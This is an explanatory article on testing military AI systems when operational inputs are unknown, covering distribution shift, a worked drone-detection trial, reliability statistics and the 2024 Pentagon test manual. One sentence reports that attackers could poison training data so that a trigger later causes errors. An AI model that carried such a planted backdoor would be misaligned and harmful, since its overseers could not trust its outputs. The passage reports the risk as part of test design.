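# Testing AI systems for national security use when operational inputs are not known in advance

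## What operational testing is and why the inputs are unknown

Operational testing is the trial of a complete military system on realistic missions, in realistic conditions, by the kind of people who will use it. Armed forces run these tests to decide whether a system is fit for use. For most of the history of operational testing, the systems were hardware such as rifles, radars and aircraft. They now often include artificial intelligence software that picks out vehicles in drone video, scores people by how suspicious their phone records look, steers a boat without a crew or drafts an intelligence summary. Testers have to judge such software before anyone knows its operational inputs, which are the sensor data, documents, prompts, user actions and enemy behaviour it will encounter in service.

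### The definition in American law

Section 139 of Title 10 of the United States Code, printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines operational test and evaluation as the "field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions, or of a key component of them, and the evaluation of the results. Its purpose is to determine their effectiveness and suitability for combat use "by typical military users". PolicyRisk's April 2026 reprint of the statute, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, shows that Congress amended the section in 2025 but did not change this definition.

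Effectiveness is the ability of a unit equipped with the system to accomplish its mission. Suitability is how practical the system is to use and support in the field. A glossary from the U.S. National Academies lists availability, maintainability, safety, training needs and the effects of the natural environment among the elements of suitability. An AI program that found every tank in a trial could still be unsuitable if it needed a data link that forward units lack.

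Engineers run developmental tests while they are building a system, for the narrower purpose of checking it against its specification. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence, in which a system that passes developmental testing goes on to operational testing and one that fails goes back to the engineers. Under the statute, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, and the Director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. Congress created the Director's office in 1983, twelve years after it first required the Pentagon to report operational test results, according to a National Academies history. In December 2024 the office issued a Department of Defense manual for AI and autonomous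 systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

### The M16 and its ammunition

The M16 rifle, which had early troubles in Vietnam, reached American troops there well before that office existed. A sales firm had demonstrated and tested the rifle, then called the AR15, with Remington cartridges that used a DuPont powder known as IMR 4475, according to the ammunition appendix of the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). The specification called for an average velocity of about 3,250 feet per second at an average chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch. Remington stood by those figures when the Army bought 600,000 rounds in 1963, but when the Army then set out to buy 150 million, DuPont said that its powder could not meet them. The officer in charge of the rifle project came to believe that the makers had filled the small order with the best of several lots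 of powder, in which case the early cartridges did not represent even DuPont's own output.

In 1964 the Army approved two more powders. One was Olin Mathieson's WC 846, a "ball" powder with roughly spherical grains, which two of the three cartridge makers used. Colt, which built the rifle, reported in March 1966 that WC 846 made it fire too fast with the standard buffer, the part that cushions the recoiling bolt. Christopher Bartocci, in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, puts the increase at more than 200 rounds a minute and blames it for a series of malfunctions. TIME's *Defense Powder Pains*, a news report of the period, also traced the jamming to the powder and described a Pentagon order to modify all the services' rifles, about 135,000 of which were in Vietnam.

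The powder was not the only cause. An Army logistics command in Vietnam blamed cartridge cases that stuck in dirty chambers, and the U.S. Army panel found that a second mismatch had caused trouble earlier. Remington had developed the cartridge in a test chamber shaped differently from the one in Colt's production rifle, which raised the pressure and blew out primers. Bartocci's complaint that nobody requalified the weapon after the change of powder goes somewhat too far, since the Army did test WC 846 before approving it. But the Army found the powder suitable for loading in the cartridge. The excessive rate of fire resulted from the powder, cartridge, rifle and buffer together, and only a test of the whole system, with the ammunition soldiers would actually receive, could reliably reveal it.

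### Two populations and two averages

The test population is the set of cases from which testers draw their trials. The deployment population is the set of cases that will arise when the system is in service. For a rifle, a case is a particular cartridge fired from a rifle in a particular state of dirt and heat. For an image-recognition program, a case is a picture and its ground truth, the independently established correct answer that testers use to score the output.

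Write x for an input and y for the correct answer. Let s(x, y) equal 1 when the system's output for x is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Let p(x, y) be the probability of a case in the test population and q(x, y) its probability in the deployment population. Expected performance is then an average of the same scores under two sets of weights:

Performance on the test population: A = Σ p(x, y) · s(x, y)

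Performance in service: B = Σ q(x, y) · s(x, y)

The gap between them: B − A = Σ [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] · s(x, y)

If p and q agree for every case, the gap is zero. It can also be zero by chance, if extra failures on some cases offset extra successes on others, but testers cannot count on that. An actual test only estimates A. Adding trials from the same test population reduces the sampling error in that estimate but does not change the gap.

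Testers can sometimes correct for the difference. In an invented example, a program identifies 95% of vehicles correctly by day and 60% by night, and 80% of the test pictures are daytime ones. The test score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. If the unit that receives the program will take only 30% of its pictures by day, testers can reweight the same two figures to predict a score of 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%, without running another trial. This correction works only if the testers know the mix of conditions in service and have tested every condition in it, and if performance within each condition is the same in service as in the test. If a tenth of the service pictures showed fog, which the test never included, the prediction would widen to a range, from about 63% if the program failed on all of them to about 73% if it got them all right. In general, if a fraction u of the inputs in service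 falls outside the tested conditions, the test leaves performance in service uncertain by u, however many trials it included.

A commander can also confine the system to conditions like those of the test. This is the purpose of an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions and tasks for which a system is meant to be used. The envelope helps only if someone notices when the system has left it.

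A mismatched test can still be useful, because a failure in a plausible setting is a real failure and may be enough to reject the system or send it back for repair. It is harder to infer from success in such a test that the system will succeed in operation, and an acceptance decision depends on that inference.

### Why nobody can list the inputs in advance

Some inputs are unknown because a military force buys equipment years before it knows where or at what time of year it will fight. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the National Academies committee's chapter on risks, gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. It also lists slower changes that knowing the place and time would not reveal: landscapes change in satellite images, dirt builds up on sensors, and an update to a sensor's software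 changes the data it produces.

Opponents choose some of the inputs. They can camouflage a vehicle, build a decoy or move at an hour when the sensor works badly. An enemy who has watched the system, or stolen a copy, can deliberately produce more of the cases on which it fails. The deployment population then depends on the system itself, and partly on what the opponent has learned about it, so even a perfect record of last year's inputs could mislead testers. The committee also considered a worse case, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that some trigger will later cause an error. It concluded that testing against all possible triggers is intractable.

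For many inputs the testers have no data at all. An adversary keeps its newest radar switched off until a war, and an intelligence agency may hold recordings that it will not release to a contractor or even to the test team. Testers usually use simulation instead. The National Academies committee favoured synthetic data and "digital twins" (detailed computer models of real equipment) when real data are scarce or too hard to collect. Such data let a test cover more conditions, but they depend on assumptions about how the unseen radar behaves, so a program that does well in simulation can still perform badly against the real radar.

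The events governments most want warning of, such as preparations for a missile launch or an attack by a small cell, are also rare, so even a complete archive holds few examples. Testers can stage more, but a staged launch reflects what they already believe a launch looks like, and staging makes the event far more common in the test than in reality.

Finally, people use tools in ways nobody foresaw. An analyst with a program for counting trucks at a depot will try it on fishing boats if it seems to help. Units also connect software to older systems after the original tests are over. In 2023, the few uses of AI that the National Academies committee knew of in major Air Force programmes were additions of this kind, made outside the normal acquisition process after the larger system was in the field. The M16 is a somewhat similar case. Its inputs changed because of a decision about powder supply,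 which no study of the enemy or the climate would have predicted.

### Three ways for the populations to differ

Statisticians call a difference between the two populations a distribution shift when it changes how the inputs or the correct answers are distributed. The shift takes three forms, and the form determines what a tester can still use from the old results.

In a shift of inputs, or covariate shift, the pictures change but the right answer for any given picture stays the same. For example, testers might try a vehicle-recognition program in a desert in summer, and the army might then use it in a snowy forest, where the right label for a picture of a tank is still "tank". Reweighting the results, as in the day-and-night example, can correct the performance estimate as long as the test included some pictures with snow.

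In a shift of class frequency, or label shift, each kind of object looks the same as before but appears more or less often. This shift is easy to underrate because accuracy, the most familiar measure of performance, can hide it. *Accuracy* is the share of all outputs that are correct, *precision* is the share of the system's alarms that are genuine, and *recall* is the share of genuine targets that it reports. Suppose a program that searches for missile launchers has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 5% of other vehicles. Half the vehicles on the test range are launchers, but in service only 10 out of 10,010 are.

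| | Test range | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 500 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 10,000 |
| Launchers reported | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 25 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy has gone up slightly, but fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. A program that never reported a launcher would have an accuracy of 99.9% here and a recall of zero. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and c is the share of launchers among all vehicles, precision is rc / [rc + f(1 − c)]. Testers who have measured r and f can work out precision for any value of c, provided that the launchers and other vehicles in the field resemble those on the test range. They usually don't know c, since the number of hidden launchers is often what the force is trying to find out.

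Concept shift occurs when the correct output for the same input changes. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72 tank, so a program that has learned to label every T-72 as hostile will be right in one sector and disastrously wrong in another, even if the pictures are identical. Commanders can also cause concept shift by changing the rules on who counts as a combatant. Reweighting old scores does not help, because the ground truth behind them is out of date. Testers have to establish new correct answers and score the system again.

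Real deployments combine these changes. Moving from a training range to a war changes the scenery, the proportion of armed vehicles and the meaning of a parked lorry all at once, and testers cannot tell from a fall in the overall score alone which change caused it.

### What learned systems add

Rifle testers faced all of this, but physics helped them work out what to test. Powder affects gas pressure, which affects the speed of the bolt, so an engineer can see that a change of powder calls for another test. A learned system takes its rules from examples instead of from a designer, and testers have no comparable chain linking a condition in the field to an error in the output. They may vary range, angle and weather without knowing that the system is responding to the gravel under the vehicles.

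The National Academies committee noted that a little extra sensor noise, perhaps invisible to the human eye, can be enough to confuse an AI system. It cited an experiment in which slight alterations to a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. If a rifle works at 10 degrees and at 30, engineers will assume that it works at 20. It is much less safe to assume that a learned classifier will work in untested conditions that fall between two tested ones. Testers can't try every combination either, since ten conditions at three levels each make 59,049 combinations, not counting anything an opponent might do. They can blur or rotate recorded images, or add noise to them, and plot how fast the score falls. This takes little effort and exposes fragile models, but it is often unclear how a given amount of artificial blur corresponds to a given amount of real dust.

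Unlike a jammed rifle, a classifier can fail without any obvious sign. Given an unfamiliar picture, it will normally return a label as it would for any other, and the committee judged in 2023 that AI models cannot robustly detect when data lie outside what they were trained on. This is also the main weakness of the operating envelope, because the system cannot be relied on to signal when it is operating outside it.

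The committee proposed continuing to test the system in service by recording what it receives and does, watching for a drop in performance, retraining the model on the new conditions, and testing it again on both old and new conditions. This would make some unknown inputs known, but only after the system has met them. It also requires aircraft and vehicles that can record their sensor data in usable form, and links to send the data home. The committee expected those links to fail in many Air Force operations, especially in a crisis or war. When the data do arrive, someone still has to establish the ground truth, which may be impossible if the data show a building that no longer exists. Each round of retraining also produces a different model, so the original operational test is evidence about an earlier model.

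## A limited instrumented trial worked through with numbers

Suppose an army is thinking of buying a small drone whose camera feeds a program that marks vehicles in the video. The army's testers have ten sorties to find out how many vehicles the program will detect in service. This trial and its results are invented, but a tester would make the same calculations with real data.

### Choosing what to vary

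The testers first list factors, the conditions that might change the result. In advice to Pentagon evaluators, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) suggests features of the target such as size and colour, features of the sensor such as its location and sensitivity, and surroundings such as clutter, weather and time of day. Ten sorties can't cover all of these, so the testers choose terrain (desert or forest) and light (day or night), which make four combinations. They plan for 20 looks on each sortie, where a look is one passage of one vehicle through the camera's field of view.

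The army owns a large desert range, but its forest range is small and closes on most nights. The plan therefore has four sorties over desert by day, three over desert by night, two over forest by day and one over forest by night.

Within each combination, the testers place the vehicles at random, and they randomise the order of the sorties as far as the range's opening hours allow. If they parked tanks in the desert and lorries in the forest, they would not know whether a lower score came from the trees or the lorries. Leaving the forest until last could also make it look easier than it is, because the crew would have had a week's practice. Because this is an operational test, soldiers from the kind of unit that will receive the drone fly it, not the manufacturer's engineers.

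Adding altitude, vehicle type and camouflage at two levels each would raise the number of combinations from 4 to 32. Testers often fly a balanced fraction of that many, perhaps 16, and estimate the rest from a model of how the factors combine. The choice of model can matter a good deal. In this trial, the program detected 95% of vehicles over desert by day, 85% over desert by night and 70% over forest by day. If the testers had skipped the forest at night, they could have subtracted 10 percentage points for darkness and 25 for trees, and predicted 60%. They could also have combined the effects by multiplying odds, a common method for percentages, and predicted 41%. The program detected 45% when they flew that combination, but they could not have known from the other three results which method to trust.

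The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that test teams have trouble generalizing from particular tests of AI. Estimating results for a skipped combination would require generalizing in this way, so the testers here are right to fly all four combinations, even if one gets only a single sortie.

### Recording and scoring

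For every look, the testers need the ground truth and a full record of what the system did. They fix a satellite-navigation recorder to each vehicle and survey a few markers on the ground. They also log the drone's position, the camera's angle, the raw video, the software version and every mark the system puts on the screen, all timed by the same clock.

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) describes a system much like this one. A detector finds people and vehicles in drone video, a tracker numbers each one and logs its path, and a third stage uses known markers to convert positions in the picture into map coordinates. Testers compare the reported coordinates with the ground truth and class them as correct, incorrect or missing. In the paper's example, a heat map showed that most errors were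 near the edges of the picture, which an overall score would have hidden.

Timing matters because the targets move. A lorry driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres every second. If a report counts as correct only when its position is within 10 metres of the vehicle, a clock error of slightly more than a second can cause an accurate report to be scored as wrong.

The testers should write the scoring rule before they fly, because the rule can change the result more than the program does. Suppose that trees completely hid 10 of the 20 vehicles in the forest at night, and that the program found 9 of the other 10. An engineer assessing the classifier might leave out the hidden vehicles and report 90%, but a commander who wants to know what share of the vehicles in a wood the drone will find needs the 45%. An operational test is meant to answer the commander's question, so the score should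 include the hidden vehicles.

These percentages measure recall, so the testers have to count false alarms separately. The most useful figure is often the number of false alarms per hour of flight, because the camera passes over countless things that are not vehicles, which leaves no obvious total to divide by. Seif and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It is convenient for comparing versions of a program on the same video but, like precision, a score from one place does not apply directly to a place with fewer vehicles. The rest of this example covers only detections.

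The raw video is worth keeping, since testers can run a later version of the program on it at little cost, but they should not share it with the developer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warns that once a developer has used test data to adjust a model, those data count as training data and give a biased estimate of performance on new cases.

### From 82% to 64%

The results are as follows. The last column treats every look as independent of the others.

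| Condition | Sorties | Looks | Detected | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, day | 4 | 80 | 76 | 95% | 88–99% |
| Desert, night | 3 | 60 | 51 | 85% | 73–93% |
| Forest, day | 2 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 53–83% |
| Forest, night | 1 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 23–68% |
| All looks | 10 | 200 | 164 | 82% | |

The intervals come from the exact binomial method. For the forest at night, the lower limit is 23% because a program with that detection rate would make 9 or more detections in 20 looks only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 68%, the rate at which 9 or fewer detections would happen only 2.5% of the time. Over a long series of trials, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The sortie over the forest at night is therefore compatible with a program that detects one vehicle in four and with one that detects two in three.

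The pooled rate of 82% is a fair estimate for a force that would split its flying in the same proportions as the test, with 40% of it over desert by day. Suppose instead that planners expect 10% of looks over desert by day, 10% over desert by night, 40% over forest by day and 40% over forest by night. Reweighting the four rates gives

0.1 × 95 + 0.1 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 64%.

Reweighting can still mislead if the forest on the range is pine plantation and the forest in service is jungle. It also makes the estimate less precise. If each condition has weight w, detection rate p and n looks, the standard error of the reweighted figure is √Σ[w²p(1 − p)/n]. That comes to 5.3 percentage points here, so a 95% interval runs from about 54% to 74%. The margin is roughly double the pooled figure's 5 points either way because 40% of the weight now falls on a group of 20 looks, which contributes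 about 70% of the variance.

Dividing the same 200 looks equally, with 50 in each condition, would have given a margin of about 8 points. The best division for this mix, with more than 80 looks in each of the two forest conditions, would have cut the margin to 6, but to work it out the testers would have needed to know the mix and have a fair idea of the results beforehand. Equal groups are a sensible hedge when testers know neither.

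### An unknown mix, and snow

Planners often can't say what mix of conditions to expect, or can only guess, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that the bias from a wrong guess is hard to quantify. It suggests measuring performance on subsets of the test data when it is uncertain how likely different conditions are. For the drone, that means putting the four rates at the front of the test report, each with its number of looks and its interval, and leaving the 82% out of the headline.

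The report should also name the worst condition, which is forest at night, with a rate of 45%. The average for any mix of the four conditions can't be below the true rate in the worst one, so a commander who could accept that rate would not need to know the mix. The 45% figure calls for some caution, because the lowest score among several small groups is likely to be partly due to bad luck, and this group is also the smallest.

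Planners who cannot give a mix can usually rule some mixes out. Suppose they are willing to say that between 60% and 90% of looks will be over forest and between 30% and 70% will be at night. Let F be the share over forest and N the share at night, with N the same over both kinds of terrain. The expected detection rate, in per cent, is then

(1 − F)(95 − 10N) + F(70 − 25N).

The easiest mix in that range (F = 0.6, N = 0.3) gives 74% and the hardest (F = 0.9, N = 0.7) gives 56%. The testers can report "56 to 74%, depending on where and when you fly", and add the sampling error. They can also use the formula to decide what to find out next. If 80% of looks are over forest, detection falls below 60% once more than 68% of them are at night. An army that needs 60% should either get a better estimate of how much it will fly at night or write a limit on night flying into the operating envelope.

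If 20% of use falls in snow, which the trial never included, and the other 80% keeps the original deployment mix, the program could find anywhere from 51% (0.8 × 64) to 71% of vehicles, even before accounting for sampling error. As with the untested fog, the lower limit assumes that the program misses every vehicle in the snow, and the upper limit assumes that it finds them all.

Assuming that snow is no harder than forest at night and no easier than desert by day narrows the range to about 60 to 70%. But the testers have no data to support this assumption, and a white background might defeat the program completely. Actual flights over snow would be more convincing. If the program found 10 of 20 vehicles on one snow sortie, the 95% interval for snow would be 27 to 73%, and the overall range would be about 57 to 66%, provided that the 20 looks were independent.

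### Why 200 looks may be worth only 42

Twenty looks on one sortie would probably not be independent. They share the same sun angle, haze, crew and smear on the lens, so a sortie that starts badly is likely to continue badly. The calculations so far do not account for this.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the outcomes of two looks on the same sortie. It is 0 if sharing a sortie makes no difference and 1 if all the looks on a sortie come out the same way. When testers average the results, each look brings its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the other looks on its sortie. With m looks per sortie, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent looks by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

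design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 20 looks per sortie and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 looks therefore carry as much information about the average as about 42 independent looks (200/4.8). Margins of error grow by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2, so the interval around the reweighted 64% widens from 54–74% to roughly 41–87%. If the army also expects to spend a fifth of its time in snow, which the trial did not test, the range becomes 33–90%.

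The estimate for the forest at night is the least certain. Its 20 looks came from one sortie and give about as much information as four independent ones. Wilson's approximation, which can handle a fractional sample size, gives an interval of about 13–82%. With only one such sortie, the testers can't see how much results vary from one night in the forest to another, so they have to take the value of ρ from the other conditions or from an earlier trial.

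Keeping the drone in the air longer would barely help. A sortie can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent looks, which is five here. Twenty looks are already worth 4.2 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth 4.8. Spreading the same 200 looks over forty sorties of five each would make them worth 111 independent looks, but the army would have to pay for four times as many take-offs, crews and range bookings. Testers planning such a trial should consider the number of sorties before the number of vehicles.

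Software tests run in sequence can have the same problem, because a fault that spoils one run may spoil the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat as unknown both the probability that a run fails and the probability that it fails when the previous run did. The assessor states in advance how confident they are that failures depend on one another, instead of assuming that they do not.

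### Trials without a failure

Ten sorties will produce plenty of missed vehicles, but some functions should almost never fail. Suppose the drone has to fly home by itself whenever it loses its radio link, and the army requires this to work at least 95% of the time. If the testers cut the link repeatedly and the drone comes home every time, they need to know how many successes are enough to conclude that it meets the requirement.

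If the reliability of the function is R, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The testers want that probability to be no more than 5% for a drone that falls short of the requirement. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, 59 trials without failure support a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence. In general, for confidence C,

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), rounded up.

Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no failures, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. At that confidence level, the required number of trials is close to three divided by the failure rate that the testers want to rule out.

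The rule can reject good equipment. A drone that is 99% reliable fails a fifth as often as the army allows, but it still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. A plan that tolerates one failure requires 93 trials to support the same claim, and testers must choose that plan at the start. If they planned 59 trials and added more only after a failure, they would give bad drones a second chance to pass. The trials must also be independent and resemble service conditions. Cutting the link 59 times over the same flat stretch of desert provides little evidence of how the drone will behave when it loses the link behind a mountain.

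### Failures too rare to test for

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

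This was the most favourable case. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock calculated shorter failure-free distances for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries, and recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies.

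Driverless cars have since accumulated mileage of that order, mostly by carrying passengers. Google's fleet, which later became the company Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock were writing. NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an undated page from a technology trade group, puts Waymo at 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Comparing those miles with human driving is still laborious. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports findings by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who had to adjust for differences between the crashes that companies must report and those that people report. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not publish theirs. An army could also learn from a weapon in service, but it would then find the rare failures in combat.

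In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had already reached a bleaker conclusion about software on which lives depend, such as an aircraft's flight controls. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers required failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours. A single copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce their first failure.

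Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to plot how a program's failure rate drops as engineers remove bugs, and extend the line. In the data they used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

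The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose the versions share a rare flaw that makes them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of hundreds. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

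The same mistake is easy to make with sensors. Suppose the army adds an infrared camera that misses 20% of vehicles in the forest at night. The ordinary camera misses 55%, and multiplying the two rates gives an expected miss rate of 11% for the pair. If the same trees hide vehicles from both cameras, the pair could miss as many as 20%, and the ordinary camera would have added nothing. Testers can measure rates this high by flying both cameras together and counting the misses, but they can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion that way.

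Neither argument rules out measuring the drone's detection rate, which is far from the extremes they address. They do apply to claims such as that a drone choosing its own targets will almost never attack a school bus. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test, they calculated an expected test time of 1.3 years even for the one-in-a-billion requirement. An image program can process recorded pictures at about that speed, but somebody must already know the correct answer for each picture. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued more moderately that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful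 case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Using evidence from before the trial

By the time a drone reaches an operational test, its makers have usually tested it many times. Seif and colleagues want testers to treat contractor tests, developmental tests and simulations as one body of evidence, though they say methods for combining the results without introducing bias still need work. They add that the developer's data are typically proprietary, so the government may receive only summaries.

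One way to combine the evidence is Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a degree of belief, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a cautious version of this to the RAND problem. Few people could justify a complete prior, so the method requires only two judgements from the assessor: how confident they were, before road testing, that the car met a stated engineering goal, and the lowest failure rate the technology could achieve. It then uses the prior least favourable to the car that still fits those judgements.

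Suppose earlier evidence makes the testers 90% sure that the drone's flight home function fails no more than 0.5% of the time, and they want to be 95% sure that it fails no more than 5% of the time. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of their belief lies on a failure rate just above 5%. The method then becomes a calculation with odds, which start at 9 to 1 in the drone's favour and have to reach 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.995/0.95, or about 1.047, so 17 successes are enough, compared with 59 under the failure-free rule. If the testers were only 10% sure at the start, the odds would begin at 1 to 9 and the testers would need 112 successes.

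The results for cars follow the same pattern. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculated that they would have to drive 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, they would have to drive 476 million. RAND's 95% confidence means that unsafe cars would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, while the Bayesian 95% is the assessor's degree of belief that the cars are safe enough.

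The result then depends on the basis for the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A rule that sends the drone home when it loses radio contact might well qualify, but the vehicle detector would not. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile, or each trial, is independent of the others. Even unlimited testing without failures cannot support a claim stricter than the original engineering goal. If the prior confidence came from flights over desert, it may be misplaced over forest, and that mismatch would then affect the Bayesian result.

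Retraining also resets the count, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that testing used as evidence for a reliability claim be done on the same version of the software. If the developer retrains the vehicle detector after the third sortie, then strictly only the remaining seven sorties count.

Simulation can also replace some live trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested programs that control robot arms by combining a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. For each real trial they also simulated the same scene, and they used the differences to correct the average from the larger set:

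estimate = average of many simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose the drone testers rebuild their 40 daytime forest looks in a simulator. The program detects 32 of the simulated vehicles, against 28 of the real ones, so the simulated detection rate is 10 percentage points too high. In 1,000 further simulated scenes, the program detects 77% of the vehicles. The corrected estimate is 77 − 10 = 67%.

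How much this helps depends on how often the simulator matches the real camera on individual looks. If the two disagree only on the four vehicles that account for the difference, the margin of error falls from about 14 points to 10, as though the testers had flown more than twice as many looks. If they disagree on eight, with the simulator alone detecting six and the real camera alone detecting two, the simulator's overall score is just as close to the real one and the average correction is still 10 points, but the margin stays at about 14, so the simulations are nearly useless. Badithela and colleagues found that their method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25%, but they also describe a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for any benefit.

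*Sim2Val* (2025) uses the correlation between paired results in a similar way, and reports needing far fewer real samples in experiments with self-driving cars and four-legged robots. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to auxiliary data without matching pairs by training a neural network to predict the real-world measurement, though the training still requires some real measurements.

Badithela and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the real and simulated scenes come from the same population and the real ones are picked at random. This seriously limits the army with the drone. Its testers could fly through a simulated snowy forest a million times, but they would have no pairs from which to calculate the correction until they had flown the real drone over real snow.

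## The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI

The testers of the imaginary drone decided for themselves which conditions to fly in, what to record and what to withhold from the developer. In the United States, *DoD Manual 5000.101* sets requirements for many of these decisions. The Department of Defense put it into effect on 9 December 2024. It applies to the armed services, combatant commands and defence agencies, whichever route they use to buy a system, and it covers secret programmes and missile defence.

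### Systems inside and outside the manual

The procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The drone's vehicle detector would normally be trained this way. The manual does not apply to generative AI (which includes language models), reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from a score), or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these systems mature.

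This exclusion leaves out part of the manual's own subject, because its title covers autonomous systems and engineers often use reinforcement learning to train software that controls vehicles. The manual also requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations", although these are mainly a fault of the generative models outside its scope. Its glossary defines hallucinations as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

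A system the manual excludes still needs an operational test. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the manual's parent instruction, issued on the same day, sets the general rules for operational tests of military systems. Testers of a language model have those rules to follow, but the manual has no procedure written for language models.

### Four datasets

The manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

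| Dataset | Purpose | Source of the cases | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Check learning and tune the model's settings | Same population as the training data | Developers and testers |
| Test | Assess the model once training is complete | May be the same population again | Developers and testers |
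| Independent test | Assess performance in operational conditions | Existing planning scenarios, with familiar and unfamiliar cases | Testers only |

The first three sets give developers a fair idea of how well the model has learned its task, but each becomes weaker evidence once they have used it. A model can score well on its training pictures by memorising them. If a developer tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck. The shared test set lets developers and testers compare results for the same model on the same cases, but a developer who has seen the set can adjust the model to fit it.

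The independent test dataset is meant to avoid this. It must not share any cases with the other three sets, and testers must not show it to the developers. The manual should be clearer about this second rule. A later paragraph tells testers to withhold "the test datasets" without the word "independent", even though they have to share the ordinary test set. A contract should therefore state which set the developer will never see.

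The independent set must include cases like the training data as well as cases unlike them, so that testers can compare results on both. Suppose two vehicle detectors each find 60% of the vehicles in unfamiliar pictures. In familiar pictures, detector A finds 94% and detector B finds 62%. Detector A has learned its task but does not perform as well in new conditions, so the army could confine it to familiar ones or pay for more varied training data. Detector B performs poorly in both, so confining it to familiar conditions would not help. Testers who had only unfamiliar pictures could not tell the two detectors apart. If they had only familiar pictures, they would choose detector A without knowing that its score might fall by a third in new conditions.

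The manual does not specify the proportion of familiar to unfamiliar cases, so testers should report the scores for each separately, as they did with the four conditions in the drone trial. They should also define "unfamiliar", since a good score in snow is little evidence of how a system will perform in a sandstorm.

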